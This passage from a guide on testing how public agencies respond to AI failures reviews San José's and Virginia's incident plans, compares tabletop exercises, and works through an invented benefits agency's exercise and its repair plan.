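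The most serious uncertainty is whether good documents lead to good behaviour. No study has yet shown that Poudyal's outcomes predict how an institution handles a real case, and he does not claim that they do. HMRC's written plan for weekly meetings that could halt the Child Benefit checks did not prevent months of wrongful suspensions. Staff may also be unaware of the rules. Times Higher Education cites a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 American higher education staff by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. It found that 94 percent used AI tools for work but 46 percent knew of no institutional policy on them. Even among executive leaders, 38 percent knew of none. Some of their institutions probably had no policy, so the survey cannot show how many people were unaware of an existing one.

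Poudyal proposes comparing the documentary results with simulated decisions, interviews, incident reviews and observations of real cases. An agency can start small by having its analyst write down where she expects the response to stall, then compare her predictions with what happens in the exercise. One agency's results would prove little, but the same comparison across many institutions would show whether the desk test identifies the right problems.

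### San José's incident plan

The six links can also expose gaps in a single plan. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, last updated in July 2024, covers AI systems run by city staff or contractors. Its five phases are preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and post-incident activity. It calls for a tabletop exercise at least once a year. One scenario for testing the plan is a city model that screens applications for affordable housing. After an update, the model begins to reject eligible families, and the staff who should check the rejections confirm them without looking.

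The plan is strong on scope. Its triggers include "failed or broken human oversight protections", declining accuracy, suspected bias and harm to people's livelihoods. It has three response levels, for low, medium and high risk. The housing failure would probably reach the highest, which involves the City Manager's Office and elected officials. However, one definition could suppress early warnings. The plan treats a near miss as an incident only if something other than a purpose-built safeguard prevented the harm. Read literally, this means that a caseworker who catches 40 wrongful rejections in a week has not found a near miss, because catching them is her job.

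The plan is weaker on authority. The City Privacy Officer decides whether an event is serious enough to activate it. She and the cybersecurity staff on her incident team may then take whatever steps they consider necessary to contain the problem, but the plan has no criteria for when to stop a system. In the containment phase, the team is supposed to isolate the affected components, which could justify an immediate pause. But an explicit instruction to pause comes only in the next phase, alongside the search for the root cause, which In-Q-Tel (2026) warns can take weeks. One officer could therefore stop the housing model on the first day and another could let it run for a month, both without breaching the plan.

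Other city documents fill part of the gap. The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) requires staff to report harm within 24 hours. It also requires the city to stop using a system that no longer produces a positive outcome, unless the Chief Information Officer makes an exception. The shutdown rule is part of a procedure for retiring systems, and it is hard to apply to a model that is right about most applicants and badly wrong about some. The policy also bans fully automated decisions that substantially affect people's rights or safety without meaningful human oversight. The benefits agency's present arrangement would probably violate such a ban, but the ban does not cover how staff should help families whose cases they had only pretended to check.

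The plan has no step for reopening past decisions. In its recovery phase, staff test the repaired system and return it to service, but nobody has to find the families it rejected, notify them or reconsider their applications. The plan lists constituents among the outside parties that staff may need to contact, asks staff to prepare messages for the website, elected officials and the media, and advises caution about releasing information. A family could therefore remain off the housing list after the city had fixed the model and closed the incident.

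Adaptation is the plan's other strength. Besides the annual exercise, staff must review each incident and draw up follow-up actions with deadlines and assigned owners. This appears to meet Poudyal's standard for a score of 3, which no university reached in any of the cases. An analyst could still flag a small ambiguity, because the plan requires a review "bi-annually", which could mean twice a year or every two years.

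On its own, the plan fails the housing case because it provides no remedy. But Poudyal's method considers all the relevant rules, and others may provide one. The City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024) includes an impact form with questions about who can stop a system, who is accountable if it fails, and how residents can correct or appeal an error. The answers could complete the chain for one system but not for another, so an analyst has to read each form.

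A completed form in the City of San José's *AI Reviews & Inventory*, for a Google tool that translates messages to the city's non-emergency helpline, shows why. The staff's answer on correcting errors was that users can fill in a form if they find a bad translation on the website. But according to the city's review, the tool is weakest when translating from Vietnamese to English. A resident who writes in Vietnamese never sees the English text that staff receive, so she cannot report a mistake in it. This matters little if she is reporting a pothole, but a similar answer for the housing model would leave rejected families without a usable appeal.

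The omission could spread beyond San José. In 2023 the city founded the GovAI Coalition, a network of public bodies that share AI policies and templates. The coalition's *AI Incident Response Plan* is a version of the same plan with a blank for the agency's name. The GovAI Coalition (2025) counted more than 850 member agencies, though that figure does not measure how many have adopted the incident plan.

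The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Starter Guide* assigns the plan to cybersecurity staff and draws on a federal guide to computer security incidents. This may explain why recovery means restoring the system. Restoring the system is often the main task after a cyber-attack, but after a wrongful benefits decision the agency also has to restore someone's income.

### Virginia's template

The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics goes further on correction. Within an hour, the official who owns the system should stop it "if possible" when it is causing material harm, such as denying benefits. Within four hours, the response team should contain the problem, for example by restoring an earlier version of the model if an update caused the error. The agency has 48 hours to notify people if inaccurate personal information generated by AI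 affected decisions about them. The notice must explain their rights and provide a contact. Within ten business days, staff should "review and reverse affected decisions if needed".

These steps cover both duties missing from San José's plan, but a desk test of the template would still raise questions. The template doesn't assign anyone to reverse the decisions, explain how to find everyone affected, provide for compensation, or require exercises. The system owner classifies the incident and leads the investigation, despite having an obvious interest in classifying it as mild.

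The template seems to understate the severity of one of its own examples, in which a fraud model wrongly flags 50 legitimate benefit applications and delays them. It classes this as level 2, but its severity table reserves that level for inaccurate information caught before it affects decisions, and puts significantly inaccurate automated decisions about benefits at level 1. One could object that a delay is not a decision. The level matters because only a level 1 incident requires the owner to notify the agency's lawyer and data governance officer immediately.

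The deadlines also need to be checked against the number of staff. The invented agency's four reviewers can decide 200 appeals in ten business days, but the fault produces 1,200 wrongful suspensions a month. To meet the deadline, the agency would have to restore payments in bulk, which only its vendor can do. An analyst who read the template without doing this arithmetic might mark the procedure as complete.

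### Tracing who holds each power

A plan can include every step and still depend on powers the institution lacks. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes accountability-boundary testing to find these gaps. The tester uses responsibility charts, decision logs, vendor roles and the design of human oversight to trace who can explain, intervene, override, approve and remediate. The resulting map shows which powers have no clear owner.

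The test is part of a larger method for boards deciding whether to approve an AI strategy. That method grades the evidence for each assumption as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. Applied to the benefits agency, the five powers might look like this:

| Power | Assumption | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Someone can quickly say why the model flagged a household | Only the vendor could, and nothing shows how fast | Asserted |
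| Intervene | The operations manager can pause suspensions | A rule allows it in an undefined emergency, but she has never tried | Documented |
| Override | A reviewer can correct any wrongful suspension | Reviewers see only the households that appeal | Contradicted |
| Approve | Someone at the agency approves updates to the model | The analyst has found no record either way | Unknown |
| Remediate | The agency can restore payments in bulk | The contract leaves this to the vendor | Contradicted |

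Poudyal's links follow the route an affected person would have to take, while this map follows the powers officials would need. Its grades also separate what an agency has written down from what it has tried, which Poudyal's scores do not. Janssen's rules on independence would help with either method. Testers should not report to the person whose project they are testing. Managers may correct factual errors but not soften the findings, and a refusal to hand over a document counts as a finding.

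Janssen has not tested the method in practice, and recommends reserving it for major AI commitments because it takes so much work. One proposed trial would apply it to past failures, to see whether it would have revealed their weak assumptions in time. Another would have several people grade the same evidence independently. An agency can use the five powers without the rest of the method, and use the grades to decide what to practise. The benefits agency already knows that it cannot restore payments in bulk, so an exercise would only confirm the need to renegotiate the contract. Once the agency has defined "emergency", it would learn more from a drill on pausing the system, because the operations manager has that power on paper but nobody knows whether she can use it.

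## Running the exercise with the people responsible

The desk test showed the benefits agency's organisers that no rule defines an emergency and that only the vendor can restore payments in bulk. They don't know what the operations manager will do when a reviewer tells her the model is wrong, how long the lawyer will take to advise her, or whether the chief executive thinks the decision is hers. To find out, they have to bring these people together and make them decide, and what they learn will depend heavily on who attends.

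### Who needs to be there

The system's owner, the official who answers for the deployment, knows why the agency bought the model and what a pause would cost. If she is absent, the other participants can switch the model off without considering that cost, because nobody will mention that the agency would keep paying 2,800 ineligible households during a month's pause.

Someone with the authority to stop the deployment has to attend in person. A deputy can only say that she would recommend a pause, and the group, relieved, will record her recommendation as a decision. If the organisers can't work out who has that authority, they have found a governance gap before the exercise starts.

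Frontline staff know how people actually do the work. A manager may describe reviewers checking each appeal against council housing records, while a reviewer knows that the link to those records has been down since spring. If only managers attend, the organisers will hear only the official procedure, which they could have read without running the exercise.

The complaints team or appeals body is often the first to hear about errors. If it is absent from the exercise, the other participants can assume that every wronged household will appeal and get a quick answer. An independent tribunal may rightly refuse to say how it would rule on invented cases, but one of its clerks can estimate how many extra cases it could hear in a month.

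A lawyer keeps participants from inventing powers they lack or overlooking ones they have. With a lawyer in the room, though, every hard decision can turn into a request for legal advice. The facilitator can limit this by asking her for the answer she would give in a ten-minute phone call. Without a press officer, the group will probably leave the question of what to tell claimants until the end, and nobody will have to draft a statement that is true in week 6, when the agency doesn't yet know the cause.

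Agencies can reasonably invite the vendor for only part of the session. Staff speak more freely about a contract when the other party isn't listening, but if the vendor is absent throughout, they will assume that it answers its phone at weekends, has kept the old version of the model and can restore payments overnight. The best person for the vendor to send is the support manager who would take the emergency call, because an account manager may know little more about the rollback procedure than the agency does.

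People who represent those affected, such as welfare advisers or claimants' groups, know what happens after an agency sends a letter. HMRC funded a charity that could have warned it about travel through Dublin, but never asked the charity. Without such a person in the exercise, officials may count a household as contacted once they have sent the letter. An adviser whose charity depends on the agency for money may hold back, so it helps to invite a second adviser who doesn't depend on it.

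The scenario card for the benefits agency lists seven managers. None of them reviews cases, works for the vendor or represents claimants, so the organisers add one of the four reviewers and an adviser from a housing charity. The vendor declines to attend, and its contract does not require it to.

### The facilitator's job

The facilitator introduces the injects, keeps time and stops people from answering in generalities. The National AI Centre says anyone in the organisation can do this, and that they need not be senior or an expert. That is sensible for a generic scenario, and someone new to the subject may ask naive but useful questions. When the exercise tests a live system, the facilitator should not work for the system's owner, and the chief executive should agree beforehand to let the facilitator interrupt her.

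The same guide has a good technique for vague answers. When someone says "We would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. People who can't name the policy may be relying on a rule that nobody wrote. If the policy has no owner, nobody can interpret it at short notice. If it exists only in a former manager's email folder, the duty manager can't consult it on a Friday evening. The technique also works for contacts. If a participant says she would ring the vendor, the facilitator can ask for the number and then when anyone last rang it.

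The guide's advice to facilitators that some questions need no specific resolution, because the aim is to bring out trade-offs and gaps, suits a general discussion better than a test of correction. If the operations manager says she needs more information before pausing the system, she has in effect decided to let that night's payments stop. The facilitator should record this as a decision and tell her the consequence, which in the scenario is about 55 households wrongly suspended every working day.

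A tabletop exercise can also give a rough measure of delay. Whenever a participant says she would consult someone, the facilitator asks how long that would take and moves the scenario's date forward by that much. The result depends on the accuracy of these estimates, and people may be optimistic about their own departments, but it still shows the group how several short delays add up.

Rank can distort the answers, because few people will contradict a chief executive who has just said the safeguards are sound. The facilitator can ask the most junior person first, or have everyone write an answer before anyone speaks. "Who can suspend this system today?" works well as a written question. If nine people write four different answers, the group can see that its members don't agree on who has that authority.

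The National AI Centre recommends opening by telling participants that the session is a safe space for finding gaps in systems and processes, not for blaming individuals. This promise is compatible with testing accountability because it covers only what people do and say in the exercise. A manager should be able to admit, without fearing for her job, that complaints never reach her, but if she then does nothing about it for a year and a real failure follows, she should not be able to claim she didn't know.

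A second person should take notes. The facilitator can do both jobs in an hour-long session with four people, but in a larger group, a facilitator who is busy writing will miss the pauses before answers, which are often worth recording.

### Three exercises compared

The National AI Centre designed its kit to need few people and little time. A session has 3 to 5 participants, including the facilitator, and takes 60 minutes: ten for the briefing, ten for a first discussion, thirty for the injects and ten to agree on actions. The participants can be staff, executives, board members or a mixture. They finish with up to three priority issues and one to three actions they could realistically progress within a few months. A small organisation could run all three scenarios in a morning and discover, for example, that nobody is responsible for its chatbot. However, the exercise would not show how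 its vendor would behave, and the group is too small to include everyone a public agency needs.

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour tabletop exercise. CISA called it the federal government's first such exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. The participants came from companies such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services, and from government bodies including the FBI and the Department of Defense. They worked through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, concentrating on what each organisation would tell the others.

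With so many organisations present, CISA could look for breaks in the connections between them, which no single company could have found. But four hours divided among 50 people leaves each less than five minutes to speak, so a facilitator has little time to follow up on a weak answer. The breadth of the topic was also a problem. In *Thoughts*, a set of comments on the exercise, Lucas called it valuable and well run but thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem to work on. He wanted to know which organisation lacked which information, and what would lead another to provide it.

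CISA's most useful idea was to draft a document after its first exercise and test it in a second. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second exercise tested a draft playbook for responding to AI security incidents, this time with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were adopting AI. CISA published the final version in January 2025 as the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities. A benefits agency could do the same by drafting a suspension procedure after its first exercise and testing it with a different group of managers in the next.

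The most informative published findings come from sessions that RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest et al., *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model with government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints. Anyone could download and run it, so whatever influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

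The officials had no agreed triggers for when an AI incident becomes a national emergency, so they spent time debating whether they were in a crisis instead of responding. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they relied on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased account of its risks. Acting against the developer was awkward because the state had funded and promoted it. Ministers would have had to admit a failure of governance and accept the political and economic damage of opposing a national asset.

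Other difficulties were more specific to cyberattacks. The officials could not tell which critical systems needed help first, because national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed those systems were. Proposals for protecting the systems ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on the systems themselves. The open-weight model was harder to monitor and to fit with safeguards. Officials disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more broadly, even with potential adversaries, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. The discussion also raised the more hopeful point that a crisis brings money and political will, which a government can put into lasting preparation.

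The participants drew six priorities from this. They wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance, regular reviews of cyber defences, and independent technical staff who could evaluate AI risks. They also wanted international arrangements that could start quickly, and a structured flow of information from developers, with public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain it. The last priority was communication, where they thought specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations would be more useful than a broad warning or silence.

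Two of these findings apply almost unchanged to a benefits agency. A complaints manager with 14 similar letters needs a threshold as much as a Cabinet does, and an agency that can't count its own wrong flags will have to rely on the vendor's count. However, all three countries used the same scenario, so some of the agreement between them may come from the script. The officials were also playing ministers, so their discussions show how experienced people reason in a crisis, but not whether any of them could use the powers of their real jobs.

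The two-turn design is worth borrowing because it shows what a good response depends on. At a benefits agency, for example, a fault might stop payments in the first turn, and the vendor might restore them within a day. In the second turn, the same fault occurs after the vendor has gone bankrupt.

| | National AI Centre | CISA, June 2024 | Shamir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 60 minutes, one scenario with injects | Four hours | Two turns, run in three countries |
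| Participants | 3 to 5 from one organisation | More than 50 from government and industry | 15 to 20 senior officials per country |
| What goes wrong | The organisation's own use of AI | A cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system | Criminal misuse of a state-backed model |
| Can find | Missing policies and owners | Poor connections between organisations | Missing thresholds and dependence on a developer |
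| Likely to miss | What the vendor and other bodies would do | Weak answers from any one organisation | Whether staff could carry out the decisions |

### Mostly attacks and national emergencies

Like the CISA and RAND Europe sessions, many of the best-documented AI exercises simulate an attack or a national crisis. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants formed a mock committee of the US National Security Council and met four times to discuss a scenario called Robot Insurgency.

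In October 2026 Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the G7 countries would hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks against the financial system, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026). The official communiqué, as quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, mentions only a discussion of cyber risks from advanced models and of ways to strengthen collective preparedness. The U.S. Treasury (2026) announced that the G7's cyber experts had completed a cross-border exercise in May and adopted a plan to hold such exercises more often.

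*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were also rehearsing, in private, for the public and political backlash that might follow a catastrophe, most likely a large cyberattack. Much of the effort is educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow. OpenAI told Curi that its teams consider a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

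None of these participants had to restore an income that their own organisation had wrongly taken away. In some ways that is harder to rehearse than a cyberattack, where everyone in the room is on the same side. When the organisation has made a wrongful decision, the people in the room caused the harm, and some of them may still be defending the decision. The officials who had to turn against FlowGPT's developer came closest to this position.

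The National AI Centre's kit partly fills this gap. Its chatbot and recruitment scenarios concern an organisation's own mistakes, and in the chatbot scenario, facilitators ask how the organisation finds and addresses the harm to customers. A public agency would still have to add its statutory powers, the appeals and the thousands of past decisions to reopen, and the kit includes no results from an agency that has tried this.

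### The benefits agency's exercise

The invented agency's exercise takes a little under three hours. The facilitator comes from another agency's audit team and also plays the absent vendor, using the contract as a script. A colleague keeps the log.

| Time | Scenario date | Decisions and hesitations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | Before the start | Everyone writes down who may suspend the system. Four write the operations manager, who puts a question mark after her own title. Two write the vendor and one the head of IT. Two leave the card blank. | No shared answer |
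| 9:45 | Week 3, Thursday | The complaints manager opens 14 separate cases. Asked what they have in common, she notices that every family lives in temporary accommodation. She would raise it at the monthly performance meeting, in week 6. | No threshold at which complaints become a suspected fault |
| 10:05 | Week 4, Monday | The operations manager believes the reviewer's warning but doubts that 40 cases make an emergency. She asks the lawyer, who wants two days. | "Emergency" has no definition |
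| 10:20 | Week 4, Wednesday | The lawyer finds no definition and asks whether a pause would breach the contract. The contract manager also wants two days. | Nobody has ever checked |
| 10:30 | Week 4, Friday | The contract allows a pause after "consultation" with the vendor. The contract manager emails the account manager because she has no emergency number. | No emergency contact |
| 10:40 | Week 5, Monday | The vendor replies that the model meets its accuracy target. The chief executive asks what the target measures. It turns out to be the share of departed households that the model finds. | No contractual limit on wrong flags |
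| 10:55 | Week 5, Wednesday | The facilitator asks who gave the operations manager her power. After two days of scenario time, the lawyer reports that the chief executive delegated it and kept the same power herself, with no emergency condition. The chief executive pauses the system. | Nine days to find someone who may suspend it |
| 11:15 | Week 6, Tuesday | The press officer suggests telling the journalist that anyone affected can appeal. The charity adviser objects that many families never received a letter. The group agrees to contact all 4,000 or so households suspended since the update, by text message and through council housing teams. | Nobody knows how many phone numbers are current, or whether the agency may give names to councils |
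| 11:40 | Week 8, Friday | About 420 appeals are waiting, and the reviewers can decide 200 before the court's deadline. The group votes to restore every appellant's payments. The facilitator, as the vendor, quotes 15 working days. The court has allowed ten. | No deadline for the vendor in an emergency |
| 12:10 | Close | The facilitator asks who will explain the episode, and to whom. The chief executive names the board. Nobody can say what the board could do apart from noting her report. | No forum with known powers |

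During the nine days, the operations manager takes advice, the lawyer checks the contract, and the contract manager consults the vendor as the contract requires. They all act properly, but each waits for the previous person to finish, and meanwhile about 390 more households wrongly lose their payments. The only person with clear power to stop this has been at the table since 9:30, but nobody, including her, wrote her title on a card.

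The desk test had missed this because the analyst found the undefined word in the operations manager's delegation but did not trace the power back to whoever had delegated it. The organisers expected the discussion to stall and had prepared a short legal opinion to hand out, but they did not need it.

The nine-day figure is uncertain because it adds up three people's estimates of how long their own work would take, made on a morning when none of them had anything else to do. A lawyer who understood the urgency might answer within the hour, and one on leave might take two weeks. The order of events is stronger evidence than the total, because the agency has no definition of an emergency and its managers didn't know who else could act.

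The log also makes the agency look better than it should, because the organisers wrote the reviewer's week 4 warning themselves and delivered it straight to the operations manager. When the facilitator asks the real reviewer whether she would have sent it, she says she would probably have mentioned it to her team leader, who has told her before to stick to her own cases. If so, the agency might have known nothing until the performance meeting in week 6. The exercise was not designed to test this failure of oversight, which may matter more than the nine days.

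Near the end, while the managers discuss the vendor's 15 days, she says that she can restore a single payment by hand in about 20 minutes. At that rate, the four reviewers could restore all 420 in one week of full-time work and meet the court's deadline without the vendor. But the software accepts a restored payment only if she records the appeal as decided, and nobody would have read these appeals. The lawyer doesn't know whether the agency may record unread appeals as decided. That question is still open when the exercise ends, but it is a much smaller problem than renegotiating a contract in two weeks.

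### When to stop talking and try it

The group should check a claim on the spot when it is easy to do so. If the contract manager had produced an emergency number, the facilitator could have asked her to put her phone on the table and ring it. The caller should say at once that this is an exercise, then ask whether the person who answers could suspend the system and what proof of identity they would need. This takes five minutes. A second call on a Saturday evening is better evidence, since a number that works at 10:30 on a weekday may lead to a recorded message at the weekend.

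Claims about what staff can do need to be tested in a drill. At 10:55 the chief executive said "pause it" and everyone moved on, but nobody at the table knew whether a pause would protect households already flagged or only prevent new flags. Payments stop ten days after the model flags a household, so about 1,300 households are in the queue at any time, some 400 of them by mistake. The operations manager can find out what a pause does by pausing a test copy of the system that contains dummy households at different points in the ten days, and seeing whose payments stop. A colleague should time her from the order to the last suspension.

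Someone should also test the reviewer's estimate of 20 minutes per account, perhaps by timing her while she restores 20 dummy accounts. If each takes 35 minutes, the 420 payments would fill almost nine of the reviewers' ten working days before the deadline, even if they did nothing else.

Nobody in the exercise proposed a rollback, meaning a return to the previous version of the model, probably because nobody from the vendor was there. It might have been better than a pause. The old version flagged 400 households a month by mistake, which the reviewers could handle, and it would have kept finding those that had really left. But a rollback works only if the vendor has kept the old version and that version can still read the agency's current data. The vendor can show this by running it on a test copy, with past cases whose correct answers the agency already knows. Even a successful rollback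 does not restore payments to households that have already lost them.

All of these drills need safeguards so that they don't cause the accident they simulate. Staff should use dummy accounts, warn the helpline, and agree on one person who can call off the drill. If the agency has no test copy of the system, the operations manager can still log in and go through the screens up to the final confirmation, which is enough to expose an expired password.

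Other gaps aren't ready for a drill. Nobody can practise giving names to councils until the lawyer has decided whether the agency may do so, and timing the complaints manager would be pointless while she has no threshold to apply. But the chief executive now knows that she can order a pause, so the agency can try one on the test copy the same week, preferably late on Friday and without warning the operations manager.

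## Turning findings into repairs

The log of the benefits agency's exercise lists ten gaps, but several have the same cause. The managers disagreed about who could suspend the system, no rule defined an emergency, nobody had checked whether a pause would breach the contract, and it took nine days to find someone who could act. If the agency treats these as four separate problems, it may write four pieces of guidance and still leave the operations manager waiting for permission. In an after-action report, the organisers work out which gaps share a cause, what would close them and who will do it.

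### From observation to retest

The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020) is a template that American emergency planners complete after an exercise. Evaluators rate performance on each objective, then describe strengths and areas for improvement. For each area for improvement, they first state the gap without recommending a repair, then cite the relevant plan or law and analyse the root cause. Repairs go into a separate improvement plan, with a responsible organisation, a contact person, a start date and a completion date.

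Separating the gap from the repair helps because people often describe a gap as the absence of their preferred solution. The agency's contract manager might report that she needs an emergency number for the vendor, but the organisers observed that she emailed on a Friday and got a reply on Monday. An emergency number won't help if the contract doesn't require the vendor to answer at weekends.

The agency's timed log already shows who did what and when, which FEMA advises evaluators to reconstruct before they ask why. The root cause of the nine-day delay is the undefined word in the operations manager's delegation, which made her unwilling to act without advice. A course in decisive leadership would not fix this, because the word would still be undefined.

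The repair is a signed instruction that lets the operations manager pause automatic suspensions for ten working days if staff report ten or more based on the same weak evidence. She must tell the lawyer and the vendor when she does. Before the instruction takes effect, the lawyer must confirm that telling the vendor at that point satisfies the contract's requirement for "consultation", or negotiate a change. The chief executive is responsible for the repair because only she can delegate this power, and she has two weeks to complete it.

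The American template has no column for a retest, so an agency could record this repair as complete once the chief executive had signed the instruction, even if the duty manager had never seen it. The column is easy to add. For this repair, the retest would be an unannounced drill on the test copy of the system, and only someone outside the operations team could close the finding.

The template's ratings also depend on how the objective is worded. Evaluators choose among "performed without challenges", "with some challenges", "with major challenges" and "unable to be performed", and the first three all mean that participants achieved the objective. The agency succeeded with major challenges if the objective was only to pause the system, but failed if it was to do so within one working day of a credible warning. FEMA's guidance avoids this ambiguity by building each target from a task, a quantity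 and a time limit, which the organisation sets in advance.

### Deciding what to repair first

Some gaps need a contract clause, such as a deadline for the vendor to restore payments. Adding a clause is cheap before the agency signs the contract and may be expensive afterwards. Others require giving staff or the agency a new power. The chief executive needs only an afternoon to delegate the power to pause the system, but the agency may need new legislation before it can give claimants' names to councils. Some gaps need money, for example to hire more reviewers. Others need a redesign of the system or the process, for example so that the model stops treating an unanswered letter as evidence that a household has left.

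A gap should block a launch if leaving it open means the agency could take something from people and then be unable to stop or to return it in time. Strengths elsewhere don't compensate, for the same reason that one broken link fails a case in Poudyal's desk test. The agency can fix other gaps by a set date after launch. For instance, the board's unclear powers over the chief executive are a serious weakness, but they wouldn't cause a family to lose its rent money that week.

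Blocking is harder once a system is running. The invented agency could return to having a person confirm every suspension, but at half an hour per flag, its four reviewers would get through only about 1,200 of the 4,000 flags each month, even if they did nothing else. Most of the households in the remaining 2,800 have really left, and the agency would keep paying them. Confirming every suspension by hand may still be the right choice for a few weeks, while the agency closes the gaps that would have blocked the launch.

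To rank the gaps, the agency needs a rough idea of how many households each one affects. With 4,000 flags a month and 30 percent of them wrong, the model wrongly stops payments to 1,200 households a month, or about 40 a day. The nine-day delay therefore costs about 360 households their income. (The estimate of 390 made during the exercise counted working days, of which those nine days contained seven.)

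| Gap | Repair | Households at stake | Cost | Would it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No way to reach families who don't appeal | Money for current contact details; a power to work with councils | Up to 770 for each month of the fault, who may never get their money back | High, and possibly a change in the law | Yes |
| Similar complaints wait for a monthly meeting | A rule that five similar complaints in a week trigger a check | About 800, over three weeks | An hour or so a week | No, if someone reads the complaints weekly until the rule is in place |
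| Nobody knows who can pause the system | A signed delegation of power | About 360, over nine days | About 35 hours of staff time, once | Yes |
| The vendor needs 15 working days to restore payments | A clause setting a deadline, or legal clearance to restore payments by hand | 420, who wait at least a week too long | A fee to the vendor, or a short legal opinion | Yes, unless staff can restore them by hand |
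| Nobody checks a flag before payments stop | A redesign, with seven more reviewers | 320 a month without any fault, 960 with it | Seven salaries | Depends on how many wrongful suspensions ministers will accept |

The first row ranks highest in severity because the loss may be permanent, even though the complaints rule affects slightly more households. The delegation ranks third, but the agency should do it first because it takes only days. If the fault occurs just once, the delegation will have taken about six minutes of staff time for each household spared.

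Hiring reviewers only to decide appeals looks like a weaker repair. The agency would need about seven more reviewers to keep up with 1,200 appeals a month, and none could start before week 12. They would shorten the queue but would not prevent wrongful suspensions or help families who never appeal.

The same seven people could do much more if they checked flags before payments stopped. Eleven reviewers would have about 20 minutes for each flag, after allowing time for the remaining appeals. If they caught 80 percent of the errors, which is optimistic at that speed, they would keep payments going to 960 eligible households in a month with the fault. In an ordinary month, when 10 percent of flags are wrong and 400 eligible households would otherwise have their payments stopped, they would protect 320. Over a year without any fault, they would protect 3,840 households, with a little over three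 hours of the new reviewers' time spent on each.

The signed delegation is far better value, but it can't replace the reviewers. The agency wrongly suspends 400 households in an ordinary month, more than the nine-day delay harmed, and no one will declare an emergency over their cases. The exercise drew attention to the delay because the organisers wrote a scenario about a sudden rise in errors. Managers who repair only what went wrong in the exercise would leave the larger and more familiar harm unaddressed.

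### Four times to record at every test

An agency can tell whether its repairs are working by recording, at each test, how long it takes to notice the problem, stop it, tell the people affected and correct the decisions. It should measure all four times from the first wrongful suspension, which in the exercise happened on the Monday of week 1.

| Measure | The clock stops when | Result in the agency's exercise |
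|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Someone able to act treats the cases as a suspected fault | Day 21, when the organisers delivered the warning; perhaps day 35 or later without it |
| Time to stop | The last wrongful suspension takes effect | The chief executive ordered a pause on day 30, but payments already in the ten-day queue might have stopped until day 40 |
| Time to tell | The last affected household receives a message it can act on | The group agreed to send messages on day 36; nobody knows when they would have arrived |
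| Time to put right | Every wrongly suspended household has its money back | Day 74 for those who appealed, at the vendor's pace; no date for the rest |

The definitions matter because each measure has an easier version that would make the agency look better than it is. The agency could count the system as stopped when someone orders the pause, people as told when the letters are posted, and errors as put right when the appeals queue is empty. An agency whose claimants gave up quickly would score well on that last measure. An average can also mislead, so the agency should record when half the households had their money, when nine in ten did and when the last one did. It can record these dates in real incidents too, so that it can tell auditors how long reinstatement took, which HMRC had difficulty doing.

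The report should label which figures are estimates from a discussion and which are timings from a drill. It should also record what each pause cost, because an agency could achieve excellent times by switching off its model at every rumour. In this scenario, each day of a pause means paying about 93 households that have left the country.

### What happened after Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, British officials rehearsed their response to a severe influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. The exercise report concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient to cope. A committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu the following February, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) that nobody at the meeting referred to that conclusion. The committee asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry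 out the repairs and did not meet again.

The board was supposed to finish by early 2018 but didn't, and it held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus remained incomplete across the UK. Scotland had done better, with eight of the 22 recommendations outstanding when the pandemic struck, including the fitting of protective masks and the expansion of social care.

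The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the pandemic work would have missed its deadline even without Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. Several witnesses blamed Yellowhammer, which took staff away from the work, but it was only part of the explanation. As early as August 2017, the official in charge of civil contingencies had warned that the health department was committing too few resources to the programme. The inquiry also blamed staff turnover and a bureaucracy that produced plans and guidance instead of the capacity to respond, and used euphemisms for unfinished tasks.

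The board's existence may even have made matters worse. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he had been reassured to learn that there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". He might have been less reassured if he had seen a list of unfinished repairs. This is a reason for the benefits agency to give its own board the four times and the list of open gaps, not just tell it that a working group is dealing with them.

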